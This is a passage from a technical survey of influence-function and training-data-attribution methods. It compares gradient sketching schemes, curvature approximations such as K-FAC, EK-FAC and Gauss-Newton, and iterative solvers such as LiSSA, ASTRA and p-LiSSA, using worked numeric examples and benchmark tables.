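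The right-hand side needs only the short vectors $P_{\text{out}}e_t$ and $P_{\text{in}}a_t$. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing each side to 64 reduces 16.8 million gradient entries to 4,096. Together, $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ have about 524,000 entries, whereas an unstructured projection matrix with the same output size would have 69 billion. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

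On Llama 3 8B, LoGra's sketches for a billion tokens took up 3.5 terabytes. LoGra then scored 79,004 pairs of a training text and a query per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, and used 15 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 75. It was about 6,500 times as fast partly because it handled 256 queries at once. With four queries at a time, as in the EK-FAC run, it was 131 times as fast. Preparing the sketches takes one pass over the data, or about 59 GPU hours at the reported speed.

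In removal and retraining tests on three smaller models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than plain gradient products. Choe and colleagues tried replacing the random matrices with the main directions of variation in the activations and output gradients. This helped on two image classifiers but hurt on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for the large models.

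### Sparse projections

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian et al., 2025) speeds up the projection by skipping the gradient's zero entries. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the gradient of a single example has many zeros. A sparse projection gives each nonzero entry a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen slot of the sketch, so the amount of computation depends on the number of nonzero entries and not on the size of the sketch.

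GraSS keeps only a subset of the gradient's entries, then applies the sparse projection to them. The subset can be random or optimized to change gradient products as little as possible. The table gives results with TRAK at a sketch size of 8,192. The structured dense projection is the one in TRAK's own software, and the times are for compression only.

| Compression | ResNet-9, LDS | ResNet-9, seconds | Music Transformer, LDS | Music Transformer, seconds |
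|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dense projection | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS, random subset | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random subset only | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

The method in the last row amounts to picking parameters at random. It reaches 89% of the best LDS on the image classifier but only 37% on the music model, so mixing the gradient entries matters much more in some networks than in others. Hu and colleagues say that nobody yet has a theory of why random subsets work as well as they do.

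A variant for linear layers, FactGraSS, selects entries of $a_t$ and $e_t$ before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient either. On GPT-2 small, it matched LoGra's accuracy (an LDS of 0.236 against 0.234) and compressed the gradients in 6.3 seconds instead of 22.2. On Llama 3.1 8B, its compression step was 2.7 times as fast as LoGra's, but the whole preparation was only 18% faster because computing the gradients takes most of the time.

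### Low-rank storage

Once the sketches exist, reading them becomes the bottleneck. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that LoGra spent 96% of its query time on GPT-2 small loading sketches from disk. LoRIF compresses the sketches further by replacing the small matrix that LoGra outputs for each layer with a product $uv^{\top}$ of two vectors, which usually approximates it tolerably well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses LoRIF to find the training data behind a model's loss of safety, gives an example where this reduces a layer from 1,024 stored numbers to 64. The inner product of $uv^{\top}$ and $u'v'^{\top}$ is $(u^{\top}u')(v^{\top}v')$, so it can be computed without rebuilding either matrix.

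LoRIF also compresses the curvature matrix. The gradient of one layer of GPT-2 small, projected to a quarter of the layer's width on each side, has 147,456 dimensions, and the full curvature matrix would take up 87 gigabytes. Li and colleagues keep only the $r$ directions in which the stored gradients vary most. They treat the curvature as zero in all other directions, so the damped inverse there is $1/\lambda$ and those directions still count towards the score.

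Both shortcuts lose accuracy. They pay off because they leave room for a larger projection, as these results on GPT-2 small show.

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 | 26 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1, smaller projection | 0.139 | 4.1 | 2.9 s |
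| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 | 16 s |
| Gradient products, no curvature matrix | 0.058 | 575 | 210 s |

In the middle and lower ranges, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage for the same accuracy. At the top of the range, it is more accurate than LoGra but slower, and still less accurate than EK-FAC. The last row uses the same projection size as the large version of LoGra, so the increase in LDS from 0.058 to 0.312 comes from inverting the curvature matrix.

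Retraining on many subsets is impractical for larger models, so Li and colleagues used a weaker test. They trained for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples to choose from, the probability rose by 0.391% with LoRIF's choices and 0.177% with LoGra's. LoRIF also used less storage. Nobody has yet tested LoRIF on a full pretraining corpus.

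All of these methods still compute a gradient for every training example. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid most of that work by training a small text encoder to predict the cosine similarity between two examples' adapter gradients. The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra on a 4-billion-parameter model. However, the score it predicts does not include a curvature matrix, and its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text absent from its training data.

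### Keeping the directions of greatest curvature

The Arnoldi method of Schioppa and colleagues chooses its projection from the Hessian instead of at random. It starts from a random vector and multiplies it by the Hessian over and over, 200 times in their experiments, each time subtracting whatever overlaps with the earlier vectors. Within the space that these vectors span, the Hessian reduces to a small matrix, and the leading eigenvectors of that matrix approximate those of the full Hessian. The method keeps the directions $u_j$ whose eigenvalues $\mu_j$ are largest in absolute value, and scores a training example by

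$$\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}\frac{(u_j^{\top}\nabla f)(u_j^{\top}g_i)}{\mu_j}.$$

Software can compute each $u_j^{\top}g_i$ directly, without storing the gradient, and no iterative solver is needed at query time.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the directions with the largest eigenvalues in the Hessian have the smallest in its inverse, so the method, oddly, keeps the terms with the smallest multipliers. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, for example, a gradient with a component of 1 in every direction has a score with itself of $1+10+100+1{,}000=1{,}111$. Keeping only the top two directions reduces that score to 11.

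Real training gradients are spread less evenly. If the curvature matrix is $F$, the average squared component of the training gradients along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. Each direction then contributes $\mu_j/\mu_j=1$ on average to an example's score with itself, for a total of 4 across the four directions, so keeping the top two still loses half. In favor of keeping the top directions, Schioppa and colleagues show that an error along a low-curvature direction changes the quadratic loss very little. They also tried keeping the largest eigenvalues of the inverse instead, which gave worse results.

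Their results are mixed. They changed 20% of the labels in a set of MNIST digits and used each example's score with itself to find the mislabeled ones. On a network with 800,000 parameters, Arnoldi with 100 directions reached an average precision of 92.9%, while random projection with no curvature matrix reached 93.9%. On a translation model with ten directions, Arnoldi reached 47.8% and random projection 31.3%. They also used Arnoldi to select the cleanest tenth of 100 million sentence pairs from the web. A model trained on that tenth scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 for a model trained on the tenth selected with random projection and 17.8 for one trained on all the data.

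Park and colleagues report that Arnoldi scores did poorly on LDS, which measures how well scores predict the outcome of retraining, not how well they find bad examples. The method also has to keep one full-length vector in memory for each direction, and Choe and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried it on models with more than a billion parameters.

### How large the sketch must be

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on GraSS, argue in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the wrong justification for these methods. The lemma guarantees that projection approximately preserves distances, but an influence score also involves the inverse of the curvature matrix $F$, which can greatly magnify small errors. Take $F=\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and the one-row projection $P=(1,1)$. The gradient $(0,1)$ has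 an exact score with itself of $1/0.01=100$. Its sketch is 1 and the projected curvature is 1.01, so its projected score is only $1/1.01\approx0.99$. The gradient $(1,0)$ has the same sketch, so the two can't be distinguished after projection.

By their first theorem, projection without damping preserves every score between gradients in the range of $F$ (the space that the training gradients span) if and only if no two different gradients in that space have the same sketch. This requires a sketch size of $k\ge\operatorname{rank}(F)$. Below that size, there is no limit to the factor by which a score can be wrong. In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is usually close to the number of examples, so a million examples would need a sketch of about a million numbers.

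TRAK uses no explicit damping, and its sketches are far smaller than this. On CIFAR-10, it uses 20,000 dimensions for 50,000 training images. Its accuracy therefore can't come from reproducing the undamped score. Park and colleagues suggest that the projection itself acts as regularization.

With damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda(F)=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

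A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the effective dimension, and one with curvature far below $\lambda$ adds almost nothing. For the eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and damping of 0.01, the terms are 0.990, 0.909, 0.500 and 0.091. The effective dimension is therefore about 2.49, compared with a rank of 4. Damping of 0.1 lowers it to 1.51, and damping of 0.0001 raises it to 3.90. The gap between effective dimension and rank is much larger when there are many small eigenvalues. If the $j$-th of a million eigenvalues is $1/j^2$ and the damping is 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 157.

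The second theorem says that a sketch size proportional to

$$\frac{d_\lambda(F)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to keep the error of every score between gradients $g$ and $g'$ in the range of $F$ below $\varepsilon\sqrt{s(g)\,s(g')}$, where $s(g)$ is a gradient's undamped score with itself. Hu and colleagues also prove that Gaussian random projections cannot do better in the worst case.

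The guarantee is weak because it measures the error against undamped scores. Over the training set, the undamped score $s(g_i)$ averages to the rank, while the damped score of an example with itself averages to $d_\lambda(F)$. If the rank is 5,000 and the effective dimension is 50, the permitted error is smaller than a typical damped self-score only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01, and the formula then requires a multiple of 500,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore identifies the effective dimension as the quantity that matters, but a usable sketch size has to be found by experiment. In three small image-classification settings with 5,000 training examples each, Hu and colleagues found that 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best attainable LDS.

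Two-sided projections like LoGra's need larger sketches for the same guarantee. Each side has to be accurate separately, so the total size grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. The proof assumes a Kronecker-factored curvature matrix, but LoGra builds its matrix directly from the projected gradients, so the result applies to LoGra only approximately.

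A test example's gradient can also lie partly outside the range of $F$, in directions where no training gradient has any component. That part doesn't affect the exact score, with or without damping. A sketch can mix it with the part inside the range, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Let $F$ have eigenvalues 1 and 0, and again use $P=(1,1)$. The training gradient $(1,0)$ and the test gradient $(0,1)$ have an exact score of zero. But $P$ maps both to 1, so with damping of 0.01 the projected score is $1/1.01=0.99$, and an irrelevant training example appears influential.

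The bound on leakage shrinks as the sketch grows, but for unseen test examples it requires a sketch size proportional to the rank instead of the smaller effective dimension. It also contains the factor $1/\lambda+2\mu_{\max}/\lambda^2$, which is 20,100 when the largest eigenvalue $\mu_{\max}$ is 1 and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.01. In the experiments, leakage fell much faster than this bound suggests.

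More damping always makes influence scores easier to approximate with a sketch, but it can make the scores less useful. Hu and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of damping usually gave the best LDS. They recommend choosing the damping on validation data with a large sketch, then finding the smallest sketch that preserves the result. Their theorems compare projected scores with unprojected damped scores, not with the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that low-curvature directions, which can be safely discarded when approximating the damped scores, may matter a great deal for predicting the effect of actually removing an example.

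## Curvature matrices and the solvers that invert them

Ranking and editing both multiply a gradient, compressed or not, by the inverse of a curvature matrix. Each method has to choose whether to use the Hessian or a substitute, and how to apply the inverse. LiSSA is only a way to apply the inverse. Koh and Liang used it with the Hessian, while Klochkov and Liu used it with a substitute that has no negative eigenvalues. Other methods make both choices at once by picking a matrix that is easy to invert. More computation reduces the error from the solver, but not the error from the choice of matrix.

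### Negative curvature and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The original estimator divides by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the step along its eigenvector, and the update moves to the maximum of the quadratic approximation in that direction instead of the minimum. A negative eigenvalue can also give attribution scores the wrong sign. Removing an example from training should raise the loss on that example, so its score with itself should be positive. But if the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.1 and the example's gradient is $(1,1)$ in the eigenvector basis, the score is proportional to $1-10=-9$, which wrongly implies that removing the example would lower its loss.

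Damping that barely makes every eigenvalue positive is risky. For example, $\lambda=0.11$ turns a curvature of −0.1 into 0.01, so the inverse multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 100. A much larger $\lambda$ makes the inverse scale all low-curvature directions by nearly the same amount, even when their curvatures differ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix removes the source of the negative eigenvalues. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and one output $u(\theta)$, and its loss is $\varphi(u)$. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss is

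$$\varphi''(u)\,u'(\theta)^2+\varphi'(u)\,u''(\theta).$$

The first term is never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Only the second term, which comes from the curvature of the network itself, can be negative. With many parameters and outputs the same split gives

$$H=G+R,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}\Lambda_iJ_i,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and $\Lambda_i$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ drops the remainder $R$.

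For example, let the output be $\theta^2$, the target 1 and the loss half the squared error. At $\theta=0.5$ the two terms are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5 and the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At $\theta=1$ the model fits the target exactly, so the second term is 0, and the true curvature and the Gauss-Newton value are both 4.

According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), the remainder $R$ is negligible when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, or when the network is so wide that its outputs are nearly linear in its parameters. In networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, $R$ contributes nothing within a single layer but can still contribute curvature between layers. In other cases, dropping $R$ discards both positive and negative curvature.

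The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ can still have eigenvalues of zero, so it usually needs damping too. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) notes that $G$ is positive semidefinite for losses that are convex in the outputs, which implies that $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped matrix as standard practice.

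For cross-entropy, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. To compute the Fisher matrix, we draw labels from the model's predicted probabilities and average the outer product of each resulting gradient with itself. The empirical Fisher matrix, which many projection methods use, takes the training labels instead. In a two-class model that gives the correct label a probability $p$, an example has weight $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher matrix and $(1-p)^2$ in the empirical one. The Fisher weight is 0.09 at both $p=0.9$ and $p=0.1$, but the empirical weight is 0.01 at $p=0.9$ and 0.81 at $p=0.1$. A few badly fitted examples can therefore dominate the empirical matrix.

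### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, makes the matrix manageable in two steps. It first discards all curvature between layers, leaving one block per layer. It then approximates each block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices.

Written as a vector, a layer's weight gradient $ea^{\top}$ is the Kronecker product $a\otimes e$, which lists every product of an input in $a$ and an output gradient in $e$. The layer's block is therefore an average over examples and sampled labels, which K-FAC approximates by

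$$\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\otimes ee^{\top}\big]\approx\Sigma_a\otimes\Sigma_e,\qquad \Sigma_a=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}],\quad \Sigma_e=\mathbb E[ee^{\top}].$$

This would be exact if $aa^{\top}$ and $ee^{\top}$ were uncorrelated. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so applying it to a gradient $V$ in the shape of the weight matrix requires only

$$\Sigma_e^{-1}\,V\,\Sigma_a^{-1}.$$

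For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, and the two factors together have 34 million.

K-FAC ignores any correlation between the size of a layer's inputs and the size of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and there are two equally common examples. One has inputs $(2,0)$ and a squared output gradient of 1, and the other has inputs $(0,1)$ and a squared output gradient of 0.01. The true curvatures for the two weights are 2 and 0.005. K-FAC multiplies the average squared inputs, 2 and 0.5, by the average squared output gradient, 0.505, to get 1.01 and 0.25, so its estimate for the second weight is about fifty times too large.

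Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared component of the gradients along the corresponding eigenvector. Computing these averages takes another pass over the data. In the example, the eigenvectors lie along the two weight axes, so EK-FAC recovers 2 and 0.005 exactly.

It cannot correct the eigenvectors, however. If the two examples have inputs $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ and the same output gradients as before, the true block is

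$$\begin{bmatrix}2.02&0.99\\0.99&0.505\end{bmatrix},$$

whose smaller eigenvalue is 0.016. Both K-FAC and EK-FAC keep the diagonal and drop the 0.99, so their smaller eigenvalue is 0.505. For convolutional layers EK-FAC also assumes that the derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated.

### DataInf, HyperINF and the identity matrix

DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, uses each layer's empirical Fisher matrix and replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

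$$\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)\Big]^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $g_i$ is example $i$'s gradient for that layer. Each matrix on the right is a multiple of the identity plus the product of one vector with itself, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives its inverse directly. For a vector $v$ the result is

$$\frac1\lambda\Big[v-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{g_i^{\top}v}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\,g_i\Big],$$

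which needs only dot products and no solver.

The swap can be very inaccurate, because a single example has no curvature in almost every direction, which leaves only the damping. Suppose 1,000 training gradients of length 1 are all perpendicular to each other, and $\lambda=0.0001$. The exact inverse multiplies a vector along one of these gradients by about 909, and a vector perpendicular to all of them by 10,000. DataInf multiplies them by about 9,990 and 10,000 respectively. When gradients point in many directions, DataInf is therefore close to using no curvature matrix. Lyu and colleagues describe DataInf as suited to low-rank adapters, which have fewer dimensions, and less so to full fine-tuning.

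HyperINF, by Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, uses a rougher matrix but inverts it accurately. For a weight matrix with gradient $V_i$, it averages $V_iV_i^{\top}$ over the examples, which produces a matrix with only as many rows as $V_i$. This treats the columns of the gradient as uncorrelated and gives them all the same curvature. The method then applies Schulz's iteration to the damped matrix $C$:

$$X_{k+1}=X_k(2I-CX_k).$$

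Each step squares the error $I-CX_k$. An error of 0.9 falls to 0.0012 after six steps, while LiSSA's recursion would need about 63 steps to do the same. But each step multiplies whole matrices, so the iteration is practical only for small matrices.

The simplest substitute is the identity matrix, which reduces an attribution score to the inner product of two gradients. It ignores how many other training examples have gradients along the same line. Suppose 99 examples have gradients of $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ and one example has the gradient $(0,1)$. For a query with gradient $(1,1)$, an example with gradient $(1,0)$ and the example with gradient $(0,1)$ both score 1. With the empirical Fisher matrix, they score 1.01 and 100, because no other example has a nonzero gradient for the second parameter.

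### Solvers that work by repeated approximation

Iterative solvers keep the full Gauss-Newton matrix, including the curvature between layers. The conjugate gradient method needs few steps, but it relies on the matrix staying fixed so that each step doesn't undo earlier progress. Using a new random batch at every step changes the matrix, so later steps can undo earlier ones. If the matrix has negative eigenvalues, the quadratic function that the method tries to minimize has no minimum.

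LiSSA works with random batches but converges slowly in flat directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping it after $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha k)$ to the damping. With $\alpha=0.01$, no other damping and 100 steps, the solver covers 99.997% of the distance to the solution along a direction of curvature 10, but only 1% along a direction of curvature 0.01.

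Wang and colleagues address this with ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner. To solve $(G+\lambda I)x=v$, it repeats

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)x_k-v\big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ its damping, and $\tilde G_k$ the Gauss-Newton matrix on a random batch. The bracket is the remaining error in the equation. Multiplying it by the EK-FAC inverse takes long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

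The preconditioner can be inaccurate and still help. Suppose the true curvatures are 100 and 0.01 and EK-FAC estimates them as 80 and 0.02. With no damping and $\alpha=1$, each step multiplies the errors in the two directions by −0.25 and 0.5, so ten steps reduce both to a thousandth of their initial size or less. Without the preconditioner and with $\alpha=0.01$, the error in the direction with curvature 0.01 would take about 69,000 steps to shrink to a thousandth.

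In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked on all four datasets in their solver comparison, while the best step size for the unpreconditioned version ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA has to rerun its iterations for every query, but it uses the same EK-FAC factors for all of them.

### p-LiSSA and its reported residual

p-LiSSA, the solver that Lyu and colleagues designed for the generalized form, repeats

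$$x_k=x_{k-1}+\alpha H_J^{\top}(g-H_Jx_{k-1}).$$

The iteration converges to $H_J^{+}g$ without damping for any $\alpha$ between zero and two divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H_J^{\top}H_J$. The software halves $\alpha$ and restarts whenever the iterates diverge, so it doesn't have to compute that eigenvalue.

However, the eigenvalues of $H_J^{\top}H_J$ are the squares of the singular values of $H_J$, which makes convergence much slower. The number of steps grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For a positive-definite Hessian with eigenvalues from 0.1 to 10, the condition number is 100, and LiSSA with the best step size needs about 345 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold. For p-LiSSA, the condition number is 10,000, so it needs about 34,500 steps, each with two Hessian-vector products instead of one. Avoiding flat directions when choosing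 $J$ can reduce this computation.

p-LiSSA has no damping term, but stopping it early has a similar effect. After $k$ steps, it has covered a fraction $1-(1-\alpha\sigma^2)^k$ of the required distance along a direction with singular value $\sigma$, and this fraction is small when $\sigma$ is small. p-LiSSA therefore avoids the bias of damping only if it runs for enough steps.

Using the same random batch for both products in a step biases the result. If two batches estimate a curvature as 1 and 3, the estimates average to the correct value of 2, but their squares average to 5 instead of 4. Lyu and colleagues therefore use independent batches for the two products. They prove that this makes the result correct on average, but their proof does not limit how much a single run can vary.

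p-LiSSA had the lowest average relative residual, $\|Hx-g\|/\|g\|$, of seven solvers tested on networks of 5,000 to 20 million parameters. Its average was 0.039, and the next best was conjugate gradient at 0.379. On the largest network, p-LiSSA with 10% of the parameters had a residual of 0.052, compared with 0.460 for conjugate gradient and 0.777 for LiSSA. p-LiSSA took 2.75 seconds on average, close to LiSSA's 2.82.

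For the restricted version, however, Lyu and colleagues defined the residual differently, as

$$\frac{\|H_J^{\top}H_Jx-H_J^{\top}g\|}{\|g\|}.$$

An exact restricted solution always scores zero on this measure, no matter how much of the removal gradient it leaves uncancelled. In their MNIST diagnostics, the best possible edit to 10% of the parameters left a residual 75% as long as the removal gradient. Under the ordinary definition, an exact restricted solver would have scored 0.75 on that network, which is worse than conjugate gradient's average.

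The restricted residual also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 leaves the update unchanged but divides the restricted residual by 100. In the earlier two-parameter example, with $H_J=(2,1)$ and $g=(1,0)$, a solver that returned zero would have a restricted residual of 2. After the rescaling, it would have 0.02, which is lower than p-LiSSA's 0.039. Under the ordinary definition, returning zero always gives a residual of 1.

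If the average of 0.039 is for the restricted version, like the 0.052, it can't be compared with 0.379, and the tenfold improvement has no clear meaning. A fair test would run p-LiSSA on all the parameters, so that every solver is applied to the same equations. Even then, the ordinary residual would depend on more than the quality of the solver. An exact solution of the damped equation $(H+\lambda I)x=g$ leaves a residual of $\lambda x$, and EK-FAC loses accuracy because it inverts a different matrix. A small residual also doesn't guarantee an accurate update. If $g$ has length 1, a residual of 0.039 along a direction of curvature 0.001 means the parameters are off by 39.

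### Does better curvature give better rankings?

Hong and colleagues tested the matrices one approximation at a time, starting from the exact Hessian. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the training length, depth and width. They inverted each matrix without damping but discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. They judged the scores by LDS, which took about 5,000 retrainings for each setting.

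More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total curvature error and loss of LDS in eight-layer networks.

| Approximation added | Share of curvature error (10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs) | Share of LDS loss (10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs) |
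|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton for Hessian | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| EK-FAC within layers | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

The table only partly supports Hong and colleagues' conclusion that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the lost accuracy. Those eigenvalues cause the largest curvature error after 10 and 100 epochs, but not after 1,000, and they are never the largest cause of lost LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix adds 4% of the curvature error but accounts for 72% of the LDS loss. Overall matrix error is therefore a poor guide to which approximation hurts a ranking most. These percentages also don't show how small the differences between the methods' scores became as training neared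 convergence.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on larger models, using two regression datasets, three kinds of image data and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same damping, so they differed only in how accurately they applied the inverse. The LDS tests used 100 random halves of each training set, and the GPT-2 test alone required 1,000 fine-tuned models.

ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. It scored around 0.5 in many, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main source of error is an inaccurate inverse in some settings and the assumption that training has a single optimum in others.

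They then tested which directions matter by projecting the solutions onto eigenvectors with curvature above thresholds ranging from 0.1 down to 0.00001. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered LDS considerably. LDS also kept rising as the solver made progress in flat directions, long after it had converged in the steep ones. These results are evidence against ranking methods that keep only the directions of greatest curvature. The advice to avoid flat directions when editing a model may still hold, because computing a score doesn't change the model's parameters.

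In language-model pretraining, curvature matrices still outperform the identity matrix, but the differences among them are less clear. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three matrices on compressed gradients from GPT-2-style models, and the identity was consistently the weakest. K-FAC did best on grammatical phenomena. TrackStar, which uses an empirical Fisher matrix that mixes training and query gradients, did best on facts. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues gave no clear improvement, unlike in the small digit networks. These tests checked whether the top-ranked texts had a relevant property, which is a different standard from LDS.

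### The case for the identity matrix

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that the plain inner product of gradients is often good enough, and sometimes better than using the inverse Hessian. Too little damping leaves the inverse unstable, and too much turns it into a multiple of the identity, which amounts to using the plain inner product. They also note that many applications only require knowing whether an example helps or harms, and for this it may be enough to check whether its gradient aligns with the gradient of the validation loss.

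Their main test used photographs, some of which human annotators had mislabelled. They fine-tuned ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training examples that each method rated most harmful, and retrained five times. The averages cover five settings: three versions of CIFAR-10, one of CIFAR-100 and one dataset of animals.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Average of five settings (%) |
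|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.90 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.07 |
| EK-FAC | 83.25 | 59.91 | 81.26 |
| DataInf | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.78 |
| LiSSA | 85.97 | 59.24 | 82.05 |
| Inner product | 86.31 | 60.59 | 82.27 |
| Squared gradient length | 86.00 | 61.99 | 82.45 |
| Inner product, five perturbed models | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.93 |

The inner product scores 0.22 points higher than LiSSA on average, though LiSSA scores higher in two of the five settings. Speed is the stronger argument for the inner product, which ran over 100 times as fast as LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf. The best method averages the inner product over five copies of the model with slight random dropout applied to the parameters, which requires no retraining.

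Unlike LDS, this experiment scores a method on how well it picks 5% of examples to remove, and ignores how it orders the rest. The squared length of an example's own gradient does slightly better on average than the plain inner product, although it uses no validation data and so can't identify which examples matter for a given prediction. Good results here are therefore weak evidence that the inner product can predict the effect of retraining. The LDS results, including the earlier ones for compressed gradients on GPT-2 small, are evidence that curvature improves such predictions.

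Yang and colleagues also trained a small network on 200 artificial points, 20 of them mislabeled. The inner product separated the mislabeled points from the rest, while influence scores mixed them together. They attribute the poor influence scores to inaccuracies in approximating the inverse Hessian. But the network has only about 1,200 parameters, few enough to compute and invert the damped Gauss-Newton matrix directly. Without scores computed that way for comparison, we can't tell whether curvature is unhelpful here or whether negative eigenvalues and solver error made the scores inaccurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the inner product can fail too, particularly when a model is undertrained and its gradients are noisy.

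Another of their experiments supports the algebraic result that DataInf is close to the identity. They used logistic regression on three datasets, flipped the labels of training examples that each method rated harmful, and measured accuracy under attack. DataInf averaged 78.40% and the inner product 78.38%, and the two differed by at most 0.08 points on any dataset. EK-FAC averaged 78.26% and LiSSA 76.02%.

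The class-removal benchmarks of Lyu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of curvature matrices for editing. The table averages their results over the five datasets for methods that change every parameter.

| Source of the edit direction | Retain accuracy (%) | Unlearn accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn (no curvature) | 83.28 | 3.09 |
| HyperINF | 83.22 | 2.79 |
| EK-FAC | 83.39 | 1.56 |
| Original estimator | 83.69 | 2.07 |
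| DataInf | 83.92 | 1.67 |

Accuracy on the retained data differs by only 0.7 points. Curvature helps more with forgetting, mainly because of 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy on the removed class was 11.60% after the TracIn edit and 4.39% after the EK-FAC edit. But a search chose the step length for every edit. Without it, an edit based on the identity matrix would have no natural length, because a gradient gives the direction of a parameter change but not its size.

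## Correcting the estimate when many examples are removed

The estimation error grows with the number of removed examples, even if the inverse of the curvature matrix is exact, because the matrix is computed on the full training set. The original estimator calculates the effect of removing each example as if all the others were still present, then adds up these effects.

### Why single-example effects do not add up

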